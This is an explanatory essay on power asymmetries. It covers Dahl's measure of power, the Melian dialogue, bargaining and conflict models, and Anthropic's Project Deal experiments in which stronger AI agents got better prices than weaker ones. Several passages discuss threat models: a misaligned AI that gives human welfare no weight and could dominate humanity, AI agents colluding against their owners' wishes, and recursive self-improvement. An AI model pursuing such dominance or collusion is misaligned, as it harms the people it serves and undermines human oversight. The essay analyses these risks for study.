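# Power asymmetries between more and less capable agents, and whether advanced AI changes them

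## Capability, power and the question about AI

A power asymmetry exists between two parties when one can get its way against the other's wishes far more easily than the other can. Empires have this advantage over small neighbours, employers over workers without savings, and adults over children. Historians have recorded what stronger parties did with the advantage. Economists and political scientists have modelled when a stronger party gains more by trading than by taking, and philosophers have argued about what it owes the weaker one. Writers on artificial intelligence draw on all this work because AI may produce a party, either a machine or a group of people with the best machines, whose abilities exceed everyone else's by more than any ruler's ever did. They disagree about whether the limits that restrained stronger parties in the past would restrain this one.

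### Capability and power

An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Its capability is how well it can do a range of tasks, whoever it is dealing with. Its power is its ability to get outcomes it wants when others would prefer something else. A capability gap is the difference in capability between two agents at a given time.

At any given moment, an agent's capabilities are a poor guide to how much power it has. Imagine a prisoner who speaks six languages, picks locks and could run a bank. In a cell, without tools or visitors, she can do almost nothing that her guards don't want her to do. A man of average ability who inherits the controlling share of a shipping company can dismiss the board or close an office in another country. Much abler people will carry out his orders because company law gives him authority and the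 company pays their wages. Both positions may change over time. A careless guard and a friend outside would let the prisoner turn some of her capability into power, and the heir may gamble the company away.

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, turned the everyday idea into a measure. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Let p₁ be the probability that B does it if A acts (by threatening, promising or asking) and p₂ the probability that B does it anyway. The amount of A's power is then

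M = p₁ − p₂.

In Dahl's example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. If the order given by the heir described above raises the chance that an office closes from 0.02 to 0.95 (invented numbers), his M is 0.93. The prisoner's demand for an open door doesn't change the chance that it opens, so his M is 0.

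In the same article, Dahl distinguishes power from its base, the resources an actor could exploit. His examples for a US president include patronage, the veto and personal charm. Capability is part of this base, which Dahl describes as "inert, passive" until someone uses it to influence someone else.

Dahl also shows why it can be hard to say which of two agents is more powerful. He could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of which had more power had no answer, since no valid scale combines how many people respond, what they do and how much the probability of their doing it changes. Capability has a similar problem. An agent may be far ahead of another at one task and behind at a different one, so a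 single figure for the gap between them always hides a choice about which tasks count.

Dahl applied the idea only to human beings and their groups, offices and governments. Extending it to an AI system is fairly easy because his measure, M, does not depend on what A intends. One can ask whether people act differently because of an AI system without first deciding whether the system wants anything.

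Max Weber defined power as the chance of realizing one's will even when others resist. This older definition, which is close to the one given above, is a favourite among sociologists, according to Who Rules America's *studying power*. Some writers use "power" more broadly to mean the ability to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* calls this "power-to", as against "power-over", and places Thomas Hobbes's definition under it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also use the broad sense in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where power is "the ability to modify one's environment". The choice of definition matters because everyone's power-to can rise together, as it did with electricity, but in a contest between two parties, one can become more likely to prevail only if the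 other becomes less likely to. A technology can therefore make both parties richer and still leave one unable to resist the other.

### The Melian dialogue

The most famous ancient text on unequal power is a dialogue by Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the long war between Athens and Sparta. It depicts a negotiation on the small island of Melos, where Athens, the head of a naval empire, landed about 3,400 soldiers in the summer of 416 BC. Spartan colonists had founded the city there, and it had tried to stay neutral. The Athenian envoys told the Melians they could become tributary allies and keep their land, or face war. Thucydides was in exile at the time and did not hear the negotiation, so the speeches are his reconstruction.

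The Athenians began by ruling justice out of the discussion. Questions of right, they argued, arise only between equals in power; otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", in Richard Crawley's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914). (The idea that justice needs rough equality had a long career afterwards, with Hobbes and Hume among those who took it up.)

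The Melians therefore had to argue from Athens's own interest. They said that the right to appeal to fairness when in danger protected everyone, and that Athens might need it one day, since its fall would invite terrible vengeance. The Athenians answered that they would take the risk. The Melians then asked to remain friendly neutrals. The Athenians refused because their subjects would see tolerance of an independent island as weakness, whereas Melian hatred would show Athenian strength. The Melians objected that an attack would turn every other neutral into an enemy. The Athenians replied that mainland states worried them little and that the threat came from islanders, both those outside the empire and those already resentful of its rule.

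The Melians then put their hope in the luck of war, the favour of the gods and help from Sparta. The Athenians called hope a comfort for people who could survive a defeat. They answered the appeal to the gods by saying that it is a law of nature that people rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same in their place. They predicted that the Spartans would not cross a sea that Athens controlled.

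The Athenians were right at least about Sparta, which did not come to help Melos. The Melians refused the terms, and the Athenians walled in the city and left a force to starve it. The defenders twice broke into part of the siege lines. Athens sent reinforcements, someone inside betrayed the city, and in the winter it surrendered. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery, and later settled 500 colonists of their own there.

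The line about the strong and the weak, often quoted as Thucydides's own conclusion, is one side's opening position in an argument, and the surrounding events fit it only in part. Ten years earlier, 2,000 Athenian soldiers had raided Melos and failed to subdue it. A year or two after that, Athens demanded a tribute of fifteen talents of silver, Melos refused, and Athens did not pursue it because its forces were busy with Sparta. Athens was already far more powerful than Melos in those years. The difference in 416 was that a truce had freed the Athenian fleet.

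The outcome was also worse for both sides than the deal on offer. Athens spent months on a siege and won a ruined town, while the Melians lost everything. Athens held the island only until 405 BC, when the Spartan general Lysander expelled the colonists and brought the surviving Melians home. That same year, according to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians waited for a Spartan army and feared that they would suffer what they had inflicted on Melos.

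### Three contests that the AI debate runs together

As of December 2026, AI systems do research-level mathematics. Within ten days in November, they helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. Humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI agents, systems that act over many steps on someone's behalf or on their own, were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders in early 2025.

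Whether this counts as advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled humans across most cognitive work, depends partly on how it is measured. But it is near enough that people now argue about who would be stronger than whom, and they often have different contests in mind.

One contest is between people, where citizens, firms or states with better AI compete against those with worse. President Trump was talking about this contest at the United Nations in September 2026 when he told other leaders that whoever wins AI "wins", as *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports. AI is equipment in this contest, and both sides are human, with human needs and fears, so a case like Melos bears on the question fairly directly.

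AI agents may also face weaker AI agents, as when a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's. Hammond and colleagues divide the possible failures into three types: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. They point out that agents can still come into conflict when each faithfully serves its owner, if the owners' interests diverge. They also list "agentic inequality" as an ethical issue. It matters because a weak agent's losses fall on whoever the agent acts for.

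Most attention goes to the contest between AI systems and humanity. Here the stronger party may give human welfare no weight, which is what the economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, means by a misaligned system. Thompson treats this as a new case of an old problem, how to constrain an agent much stronger than its subjects, and compares it with Viking raiders, feudal lords and predatory governments. He disputes what he calls the standard narrative, "power + misalignment = doom". In his model, the worst outcome requires that humans cannot punish the system, that they have no rival system to flee to, and that the system places little value on its own future gains. Much of this reassurance depends on humans continuing to produce something the system can use, which gives it a reason to keep them alive.

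Evidence about one of these contests does not necessarily apply to the others. If every country had an equally good AI system, the gap between states would shrink, but any gap between AI systems and humanity as a whole would remain. An experiment in which one AI agent out-bargains another provides little evidence about conquest. The contests can also affect each other. A government that hands its army and police to AI agents to beat a rival gains a lead over that rival but also becomes dependent on the agents.

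### The argument and its main rival

The case that AI would break the historical pattern rests on four premises:

1. AI makes capability gaps larger and faster-moving.
2. AI removes the strong side's need for the weak, whether as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or trading partners.
3. AI makes deals between the strong and the weak harder to keep.
4. AI can make a lead permanent.

If all four premises hold, a weaker party would have little to bargain with, little reason to trust a promise, and no prospect of outlasting its opponent. But someone can accept some of the premises and reject others. Athens was far stronger than Melos in 416 BC but was defeated within twelve years, so a large gap in power does not imply a lasting one. Some premises are also linked. A party that expects to be much stronger next year has a reason to break this year's promise, so evidence that gaps change quickly is some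 evidence that deals will fail.

How much each premise matters depends on the contest. Between AI systems and humanity, the premise about need seems to matter most, because a system that depended on human labour would have a reason to keep people alive and productive even if it were indifferent to them. Between states, the premise about permanence may matter more, because rivals have usually been able to copy a weapon or find new allies, given time.

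The argument also includes a step from capability to power, which its proponents do not always spell out. Like the gifted prisoner, an AI system that can outthink anyone has little power if it runs on an isolated computer whose operators ignore it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to that step. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they deny that power must follow. They think people can and should keep control at the step from capability to power, whereas their opponents concentrate on making very powerful systems benign. They see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

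A new method takes effect in stages. Researchers invent it, companies build products on it, people decide to use the products, and organizations then rearrange their work. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that this last stage will take decades. Electric dynamos brought little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but a similar loop of practice and improvement took two decades for self-driving cars, because each mistake on a road can hurt someone.

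On this account, AI will not suddenly make the strong much stronger, and the premise about need is also wrong, because people will move to tasks that machines do not yet do, including supervising the machines. They also question the idea of a contest between AI and humanity. They think the right comparison is between AI and people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is the more intelligent of the two.

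The historical cases are better evidence that ordinary businesses adopt technology slowly than they are for a general claim about power. A factory owner can wait for a reliable machine, but a state at war or a criminal group breaking into computers may accept a high rate of failure if the successes are valuable enough. Slow adoption also delays both the leader's use of a new method and the laggards' efforts to catch up. The essay lists inequality among the likely harms of a normal technology, so it is much more reassuring about the balance of power between AI systems and humanity than about the balance between rich and poor users of AI.

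In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any one laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, took the Riemann proof as a sign that this discontinuity may be close. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the methods behind the proof should extend to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check every line of a proof and a failed attempt harms nobody.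 Much of AI research can be tested in a similar way, but there are far fewer such tests for supplying an army or governing a hostile province.

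## How a capability gap turns into a larger share

Most dealings between unequal parties end in an agreement on a wage, a price, a tribute or a new border, and the stronger side's advantage lies in the terms. Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory used to predict those terms. In its simplest problem, two parties can share a prize of size 1 if they agree how to divide it.

Greater capability can get a party a larger share in at least five ways. The party may have better alternatives if talks fail, more patience, a better chance of taking the prize by force, better information about the other side, or a better way to commit itself in advance. The less capable party can also have some of these advantages.

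### Better alternatives

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the two sides reach no deal. The surplus is the total value of a deal minus both disagreement payoffs. Suppose a company and a programmer can together earn $1 million from a project. Without a deal, the company will earn $0.5 million by giving the work to someone slower, and the programmer will earn $0.1 million elsewhere. The surplus, in millions of dollars, is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

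In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) set out four conditions that an agreement between two rational parties should meet. No other available deal should be better for both. Parties in interchangeable positions should get the same. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome, and neither should changing the units that measure either side's satisfaction. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

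If the company gets x, it gains x − 0.5 and the programmer gains (1 − x) − 0.1. The product (x − 0.5)(0.9 − x) is largest when x is 0.7, so the company gets 0.7 and the programmer gets 0.3, a gain of 0.2 for each. When the parties can pay each other in money and value each extra dollar equally, the rule always gives each side its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus.

The company gets a larger share only because it would do better without a deal, since Nash assumed that the two parties are "equal in bargaining skill". Its share rises by 0.05 if its own alternative improves by 0.1 or if the programmer's gets worse by 0.1, so it has a reason to have her blacklisted. Nash's 1950 theory left out such tactics by assuming that neither party could affect the other's welfare without consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

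A new capability may therefore help or hurt the weaker side, depending on whether its owner can use it alone. If the company buys a tool that doubles the value of the joint project to 2 but is useless without the programmer, the disagreement payoffs stay the same, the surplus grows to 1.4, and the programmer's income rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If the company instead buys a tool that does most of her job, the company's disagreement payoff might rise to 0.8. The surplus then shrinks to 0.1 and her income falls to 0.15.

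Attitudes to risk also affect how the prize is divided. In Rasmusen's model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), bargainers choose how tough to be, more toughness makes a breakdown more likely, and the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. Nash's rule gives the same result. If two parties both get nothing without a deal, and one values money linearly while the other values it by its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to it as the whole, the second party gets a third of the prize. Poor people are often the more risk-averse party, since losing a deal would hurt them much more than getting a bad price.

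### Patience

Nash's theory picks out a division but leaves out the haggling that leads to it, which Rubinstein (1982) described in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players take turns to propose a division. If the other player accepts, the game ends; otherwise, he makes his own proposal in the next round. Delay makes a share worth less to each player, who gives next round's payoff a weight δ below 1. A player whose δ is 0.9 values a share next round at 90 per cent of the same share now.

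Let x be what player 1 gets when she proposes, and y what player 2 gets when he proposes. When she proposes, he could refuse and get y a round later, which is worth δ₂y to him now. She offers him exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the two together gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

When she proposes first, with δ₁ at 0.9 and δ₂ at 0.8, she gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and he accepts the other 0.29 at once. If he proposes first, he gets about 0.36 and she still gets 0.64. As the time between offers shrinks, going first matters less, and her share approaches 0.68 whoever starts. The patient player gains because both know that she could wait, though nobody does in this model.

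Adam Smith explained low wages in much the same way in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A landlord, farmer or merchant who employed nobody could generally live for a year or two on what he already had. Many workmen could not last a week without work, few could last a month and hardly any a year. Smith granted that master and workman might need each other equally in the long run, "but the necessity is not so immediate" for the master, which in Rubinstein's terms means that the workman has a low δ.

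Smith added that masters were fewer and so could more easily agree among themselves to hold wages down, and that the law banned combinations of workmen but not of masters. None of these advantages required a master to be better than his workmen at any task. Masters could also lose them where they needed more workers every year, because they then bid against one another. In the province of New York, for example, common labourers earned the equivalent of two shillings sterling a day, more than in London, although England was richer. Smith thought that even where masters had the advantage, wages could not stay for long below what a family needed to live on, because the workmen would die out. Since this limit depends on employers needing workmen, it does not protect workers whom nobody needs.

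A small difference between the parties can have a very large effect on their shares if each loses a fixed sum per round of delay instead of a fraction of the prize. Rubinstein proved that the party that loses less per round then gets the whole prize if it proposes first. If the prize is 1 and the parties lose 0.01 and 0.02 per round, the party losing 0.01 still gets 0.99 when the other proposes first.

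Real people don't bargain by rational calculation alone. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, subjects with unequal discount factors tended to refuse inequitable offers, and fairness and learning also shaped the outcomes. Being willing to reject a bad deal out of anger gives weaker bargainers some protection, at least against opponents who expect them to do so.

### Force

In the cases so far, each party needed the other's consent. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a model in which one side can attack. The holder of a territory makes a single offer to a challenger who wants more of it. If they fight, the challenger wins the whole territory with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction c of its value. The challenger therefore expects to get p(1 − c) of the territory's original value from fighting.

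With p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the challenger would get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from fighting, so the holder must offer 0.72 to prevent an attack. Conceding leaves the holder with 0.28, while fighting would give it 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The difference of 0.10 is what the war would have destroyed, and the holder keeps all of it because the challenger gets 0.72 either way. The same argument works for any p, so the holder prefers to concede however strong the challenger is, as long as war destroys something.

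If the challenger made the final offer instead, it could demand 0.82 and leave the holder with the 0.18 it would expect from war. Nash's rule, with the war payoffs as disagreement payoffs, gives the midpoint between the two final-offer outcomes, which is 0.77 for the challenger and 0.23 for the holder. The military balance therefore determines most of the division, and negotiation affects only how the last 0.10 is split.

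The threat works only if the challenger would gain by carrying it out. A challenger that already controlled 0.75 of this territory would lose by attacking, so the holder could ignore its threat. In this model, a large capability gap is dangerous to the weaker side when that side holds more than it could expect to keep in a war.

Powell uses the model partly to show its weakness. It implies that a government that knew exactly what a dissatisfied rival wanted would always concede enough to avoid war. But in the 1930s, Britain made larger and larger concessions to Germany while unsure how much Hitler wanted. As Britain grew more certain, it became less willing to concede, and it finally went to war. Powell looks for the explanation mainly in large, rapid changes in p, which a one-round model leaves out.

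Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, give another reason why a strong party might fight even with complete information. Both sides have to pay for armies, legal teams or strike funds before they know whether there will be a fight. If both expect to bargain, each spends heavily to improve its bargaining position, and they spend similar amounts unless their costs differ. If both expect a fight and one is much stronger, the weaker side invests far less and total spending can fall. When the gap is large enough, the stronger side prefers to fight, because it can spend less and its probability of winning can be higher than the share it would have got by bargaining.

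Schaller and Skaperdas point out that every foreign war the United States had fought since its 1983 invasion of Grenada was against a far weaker military power. This pattern fits their model, but it would also fit many others. The laboratory experiments they review did not test their mechanism, and gave mixed results on the broader question of whether unequal strength leads to more conflict.

### Information

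A strong party that does not know how much its opponent will tolerate has to guess how much to demand. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models a coercer that demands part of something the target owns. The target may be weak, or it may be tough, meaning that war would harm it relatively little. The coercer can make a modest demand that both types would accept or a large one that only a weak target would accept.

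An invented example shows how strength affects this choice. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the target is tough. One coercer has a 0.4 chance of winning a war. The war would do 0.2 of damage to the coercer, and 0.1 to a tough target or 0.2 to a weak one. The coercer can safely demand 0.5, which is its chance of winning plus the damage to a tough target. Demanding 0.6 would bring it only 0.48 on average, because that would sometimes lead to war, so it asks for 0.5 and gets it.

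Now suppose the coercer is stronger: it has a 0.5 chance of winning, loses only 0.1 by fighting, and can hurt either type twice as much. Its safe demand is 0.7, but demanding 0.9 brings 0.75 on average. It therefore demands 0.9, and its threat fails 30 per cent of the time. Greater strength has made failure more likely but raised the coercer's expected payoff.

Sechser's main example is Stalin's attempt in 1939 to get a naval base, several islands and a new border from Finland. Stalin was confident that the Finns would not dare resist, and he moved little from his original demands. Finland refused, the Soviet Union attacked, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Finland eventually ceded more land than Stalin had asked for. Sechser also reports that threats tend to fail more often when the state making them has an advantage in nuclear weapons. This supports his model only weakly, since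 powerful states may pick harder cases.

The stronger coercer in the example would do even better if it could tell which type of target it faced. It would demand 0.9 from weak targets and 0.7 from tough ones, and collect 0.84 on average without ever fighting. A coercer with perfect information would never start a war by mistake, but it would leave every target with no more than it could have got by fighting. When a coercer can't tell the types apart and makes the smaller demand to be safe, weak targets keep more than they could have got by fighting.

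Mediation can't always remove the danger of war. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that when each side knows its own military strength but not its opponent's, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will accept only a large share. But if claiming to be strong were enough to get one, weak sides would claim to be strong too, and only some risk of war deters them. The problem is milder when both sides know the balance of power and are unsure only about how much the other minds fighting. A mediator can then propose a division in proportion to strength, and both sides will accept it.

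### Commitment and the uses of weakness

Up to this point, greater capability has usually brought a higher expected payoff. But the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that intelligence, wealth, physical strength and military force are "by no means universal advantages" in a negotiation and often have the opposite effect. The outcome depends on the ability to bind oneself, and weak or stubborn parties sometimes have more of it.

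His example is the sale of a house. It is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would take $16,000 rather than lose the sale. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and stands to forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the contract. The seller can now have $16,000 or nothing, even though both of them know what the house was worth to the buyer. (Schelling noticed a flaw in the plan. The seller could find the third party and pay a small sum to have the bet cancelled.)

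The buyer had to arrange his constraint, but other people already have one. An agent whose employers have forbidden him to pay more than a certain price has a stronger position than an owner who is free to decide. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A government that can't collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse to a competent one. Threats also don't work on someone who can't receive messages.

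Bargaining tactics that rely on being unable to concede work only if the other side knows about the constraint, believes it, and still prefers giving in to having no deal. The Melians firmly refused to submit, but Athens preferred a siege to looking weak in front of its subjects. A weak party gains the most from its weakness when its ruin would hurt the strong party. Capability can also help a party bind itself. For example, a buyer can bet a third party that it won't pay above a certain price, and a rich buyer can bet more, so it would lose more by conceding.

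Commitment becomes dangerous when both sides try it. Schelling imagined a buyer and seller who bargain by post in a culture where certain oaths are binding. If each signs a final offer before the other's letter arrives, there can be no sale. Baliga and Sjöström give a real example from the 1750s, when the French and British governments sent expeditions into the Ohio River Valley and built forts to establish claims. Neither government wanted a war, but local commanders made decisions that led to clashes, and neither side could back down.

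The bargaining rules also affect who gets the larger share. In Rubinstein's game, if both players have a discount factor δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 and the other player gets about 0.47. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the size of the share. As the game gets longer and the costs approach zero, the shares approach the same values, but the larger one goes to the player who proposes second.

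### The paradox of power

Weaker parties can also gain by fighting harder. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones. He reasoned that a poor party has less to gain from peaceful production, so it rationally puts a larger share of its resources into the struggle.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, set out a simple version. Each side divides its resources between production and weapons. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and they divide the pool by actual or threatened force. If w₁ and w₂ are the two sides' weapons, side 1 gets the fraction

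w₁ᵐ / (w₁ᵐ + w₂ᵐ).

The number m measures how decisive conflict is. When m is 1, a side with twice the weapons gets twice the share. When m is larger, a small lead in weapons brings a large lead in the outcome. The table shows three cases, with the richer side's figure first in each row.

| Starting resources | m | Spent on weapons | Total output | Final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
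| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.22 and 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.47 and 0.22 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 6 | 0.38 and 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.26 and 0.06 |

With resources of 0.7 and 0.3 and m at 1, both sides build the same quantity of weapons, which takes about a third of the rich side's resources and five-sixths of the poor side's. They end up equal, with 0.25 each, which Hirshleifer calls the strong form of the paradox. In peace the rich side could have produced 0.7 and the poor side 0.3, so both are worse off, and the poor side has caught up only because the rich side lost far more.

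A larger gap in resources weakens the paradox. If the poor side starts with a tenth of all resources, it devotes everything to weapons but still arms less than the rich side. Even so, it goes from having a ninth as much as its rival to almost half as much. When conflict is very decisive, the paradox fails. With m at 6, a rich side that starts with 70 per cent of all resources ends with about 80 per cent of the output, but that output is so small that both sides would have been much better off disarming.

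Being better at production can even be a disadvantage. Suppose the two sides have equal resources, m is 1, and one side is four times as productive as the other. The productive side gives up four times as much output for each unit of resources it puts into weapons, so it makes half as many weapons and gets only a third of the total.

All these results assume that both sides turn resources into weapons at the same rate. A party that was better at making both weapons and goods could escape the paradox, so anyone facing an opponent that is superior at nearly everything has little reason to be reassured by the model. The paradox also depends on the type of conflict. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models a group whose members fight each other over resources while the group also fights an outside rival. The paradox held inside the group but not between groups.

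Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects. Most subjects behaved much like the model's self-interested players, even though the two sides together would have earned more by cooperating. Play drifted somewhat towards cooperation, and more so when people kept the same partner from round to round. That gives a weak party some reason to prefer long relationships to single encounters.

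### AI agents that commit before they bargain

People can usually get out of their commitments. They can break a vow, bribe a witness or change an agent's instructions. AI agents may be able to make stronger commitments, for example if other agents can inspect how they work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how conflicts between AI systems might arise, has published a model of bargaining between such agents. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, who may be dividing computing power or settling a lawsuit. In the model, most of the important choices come before the bargaining starts.

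In the early phase, each agent chooses a "program", a procedure that later determines what it demands and what it does if the talks fail. A program can depend on the other agent's program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually lead him to give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree.

Alice's results depend heavily on whom she meets. If Bob's program yields to any firm demand, she takes the whole prize. If Bob runs the same program as she does, neither can prove that the other will accept less than half, and both settle for half. If Bob has already locked in a demand for 70 per cent, they fight, which leaves both worse off. This is the same situation as in Schelling's house sale, except that Alice can make her firmness conditional on what she learns.

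During the early phase, the agents can also open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Bob has a reason to commit to a high demand only if he expects Alice to find out and adjust. Alice can remove that reason by closing her channel until she is ready to make her own commitment. But Bob may do the same, and each may then commit without knowing what the other has done.

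A more capable agent can use the extra time before bargaining to think through more strategies, find better ways to prove that its commitments are real, or hand its decisions to a successor built to keep those commitments. But a cruder rival would want to commit against an agent that is very good at predicting it and responding sensibly.

DiGiovanni's model offers a way to think about such cases but no formula for how the prize is divided. It assumes that there are only two agents, that their commitments are fully credible, and that neither has private information. It also leaves out the choices of the humans who build the agents. Experiments are needed to learn how existing AI agents bargain. Unlike Nash and Rubinstein, DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents' strategies fit together or that each agent correctly foresees what the other will do. Two highly capable agents can therefore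 still commit to demands that add up to more than the prize.

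## Experiments in which AI agents of unequal capability bargain

Nash's theory assumes that both sides bargain equally well. The effect of unequal skill is hard to isolate by observing people, because skilled negotiators often also have more money and better alternatives. With AI agents, a researcher can change the model that runs one agent, keep the goods and the other side the same, and see how the deal changes.

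### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in December 2025, in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging system and closed deals without consulting the volunteers.

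Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, then its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners then met to exchange the goods. Until the end, participants did not know which market was real or how the four differed.

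Opus got better prices than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030, meaning that if the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred). An Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Their items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.057).

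The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Opus did better with the ruby partly because it opened higher and partly because rival bidders gave it a better disagreement payoff in any single negotiation.

Anthropic randomly assigned models to participants but did not randomize which deals took place. It notes that if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may overstate their advantage. This possibility matters more for the theory of bargaining than for the bike's owner, who gets less money with Haiku in either case.

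### Whether the losing side noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side and either end meant that it badly favoured one side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for those by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked their bundles of purchases and sales from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345).

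Anthropic concluded that people with worse agents might not realize they were worse off, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Seventeen out of 28 is 61 per cent, and with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, so the survey could have missed a real preference for Opus. Complaints in opposite directions can also cancel out to give an average fairness rating near 4. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars.

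On the other hand, these participants had an unusually good chance of noticing, because they saw the results of all four markets. An ordinary customer whose agent sells a bike for $38 never sees the $65 deal that a better agent would have made.

### Instructions and tools

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the asking prices they had set in their interviews, which were about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on what sellers received. It also didn't make a sale more likely or save buyers money.

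Anthropic then ran a more controlled experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. The researchers re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model made more difference than the instructions. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one. The markets' main weakness was that the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent could tell which of two books its owner preferred 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

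Instructions mattered more in a competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran for *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained with one another in more than 180,000 negotiations, and the strategy they chose was a central influence on the results. These entrants were trying to win, whereas a typical employee in Project Deal gave a sentence or two about style, which may explain much of the difference.

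*PieArena* (2026), which compares AI negotiators with business students, found that adding software to help models negotiate improved weaker models a lot and leading models modestly. The owner of a weaker model can therefore close some of the gap with better instructions and tools, provided the owner of the stronger model has not already done the same.

### Larger gains and unequal shares

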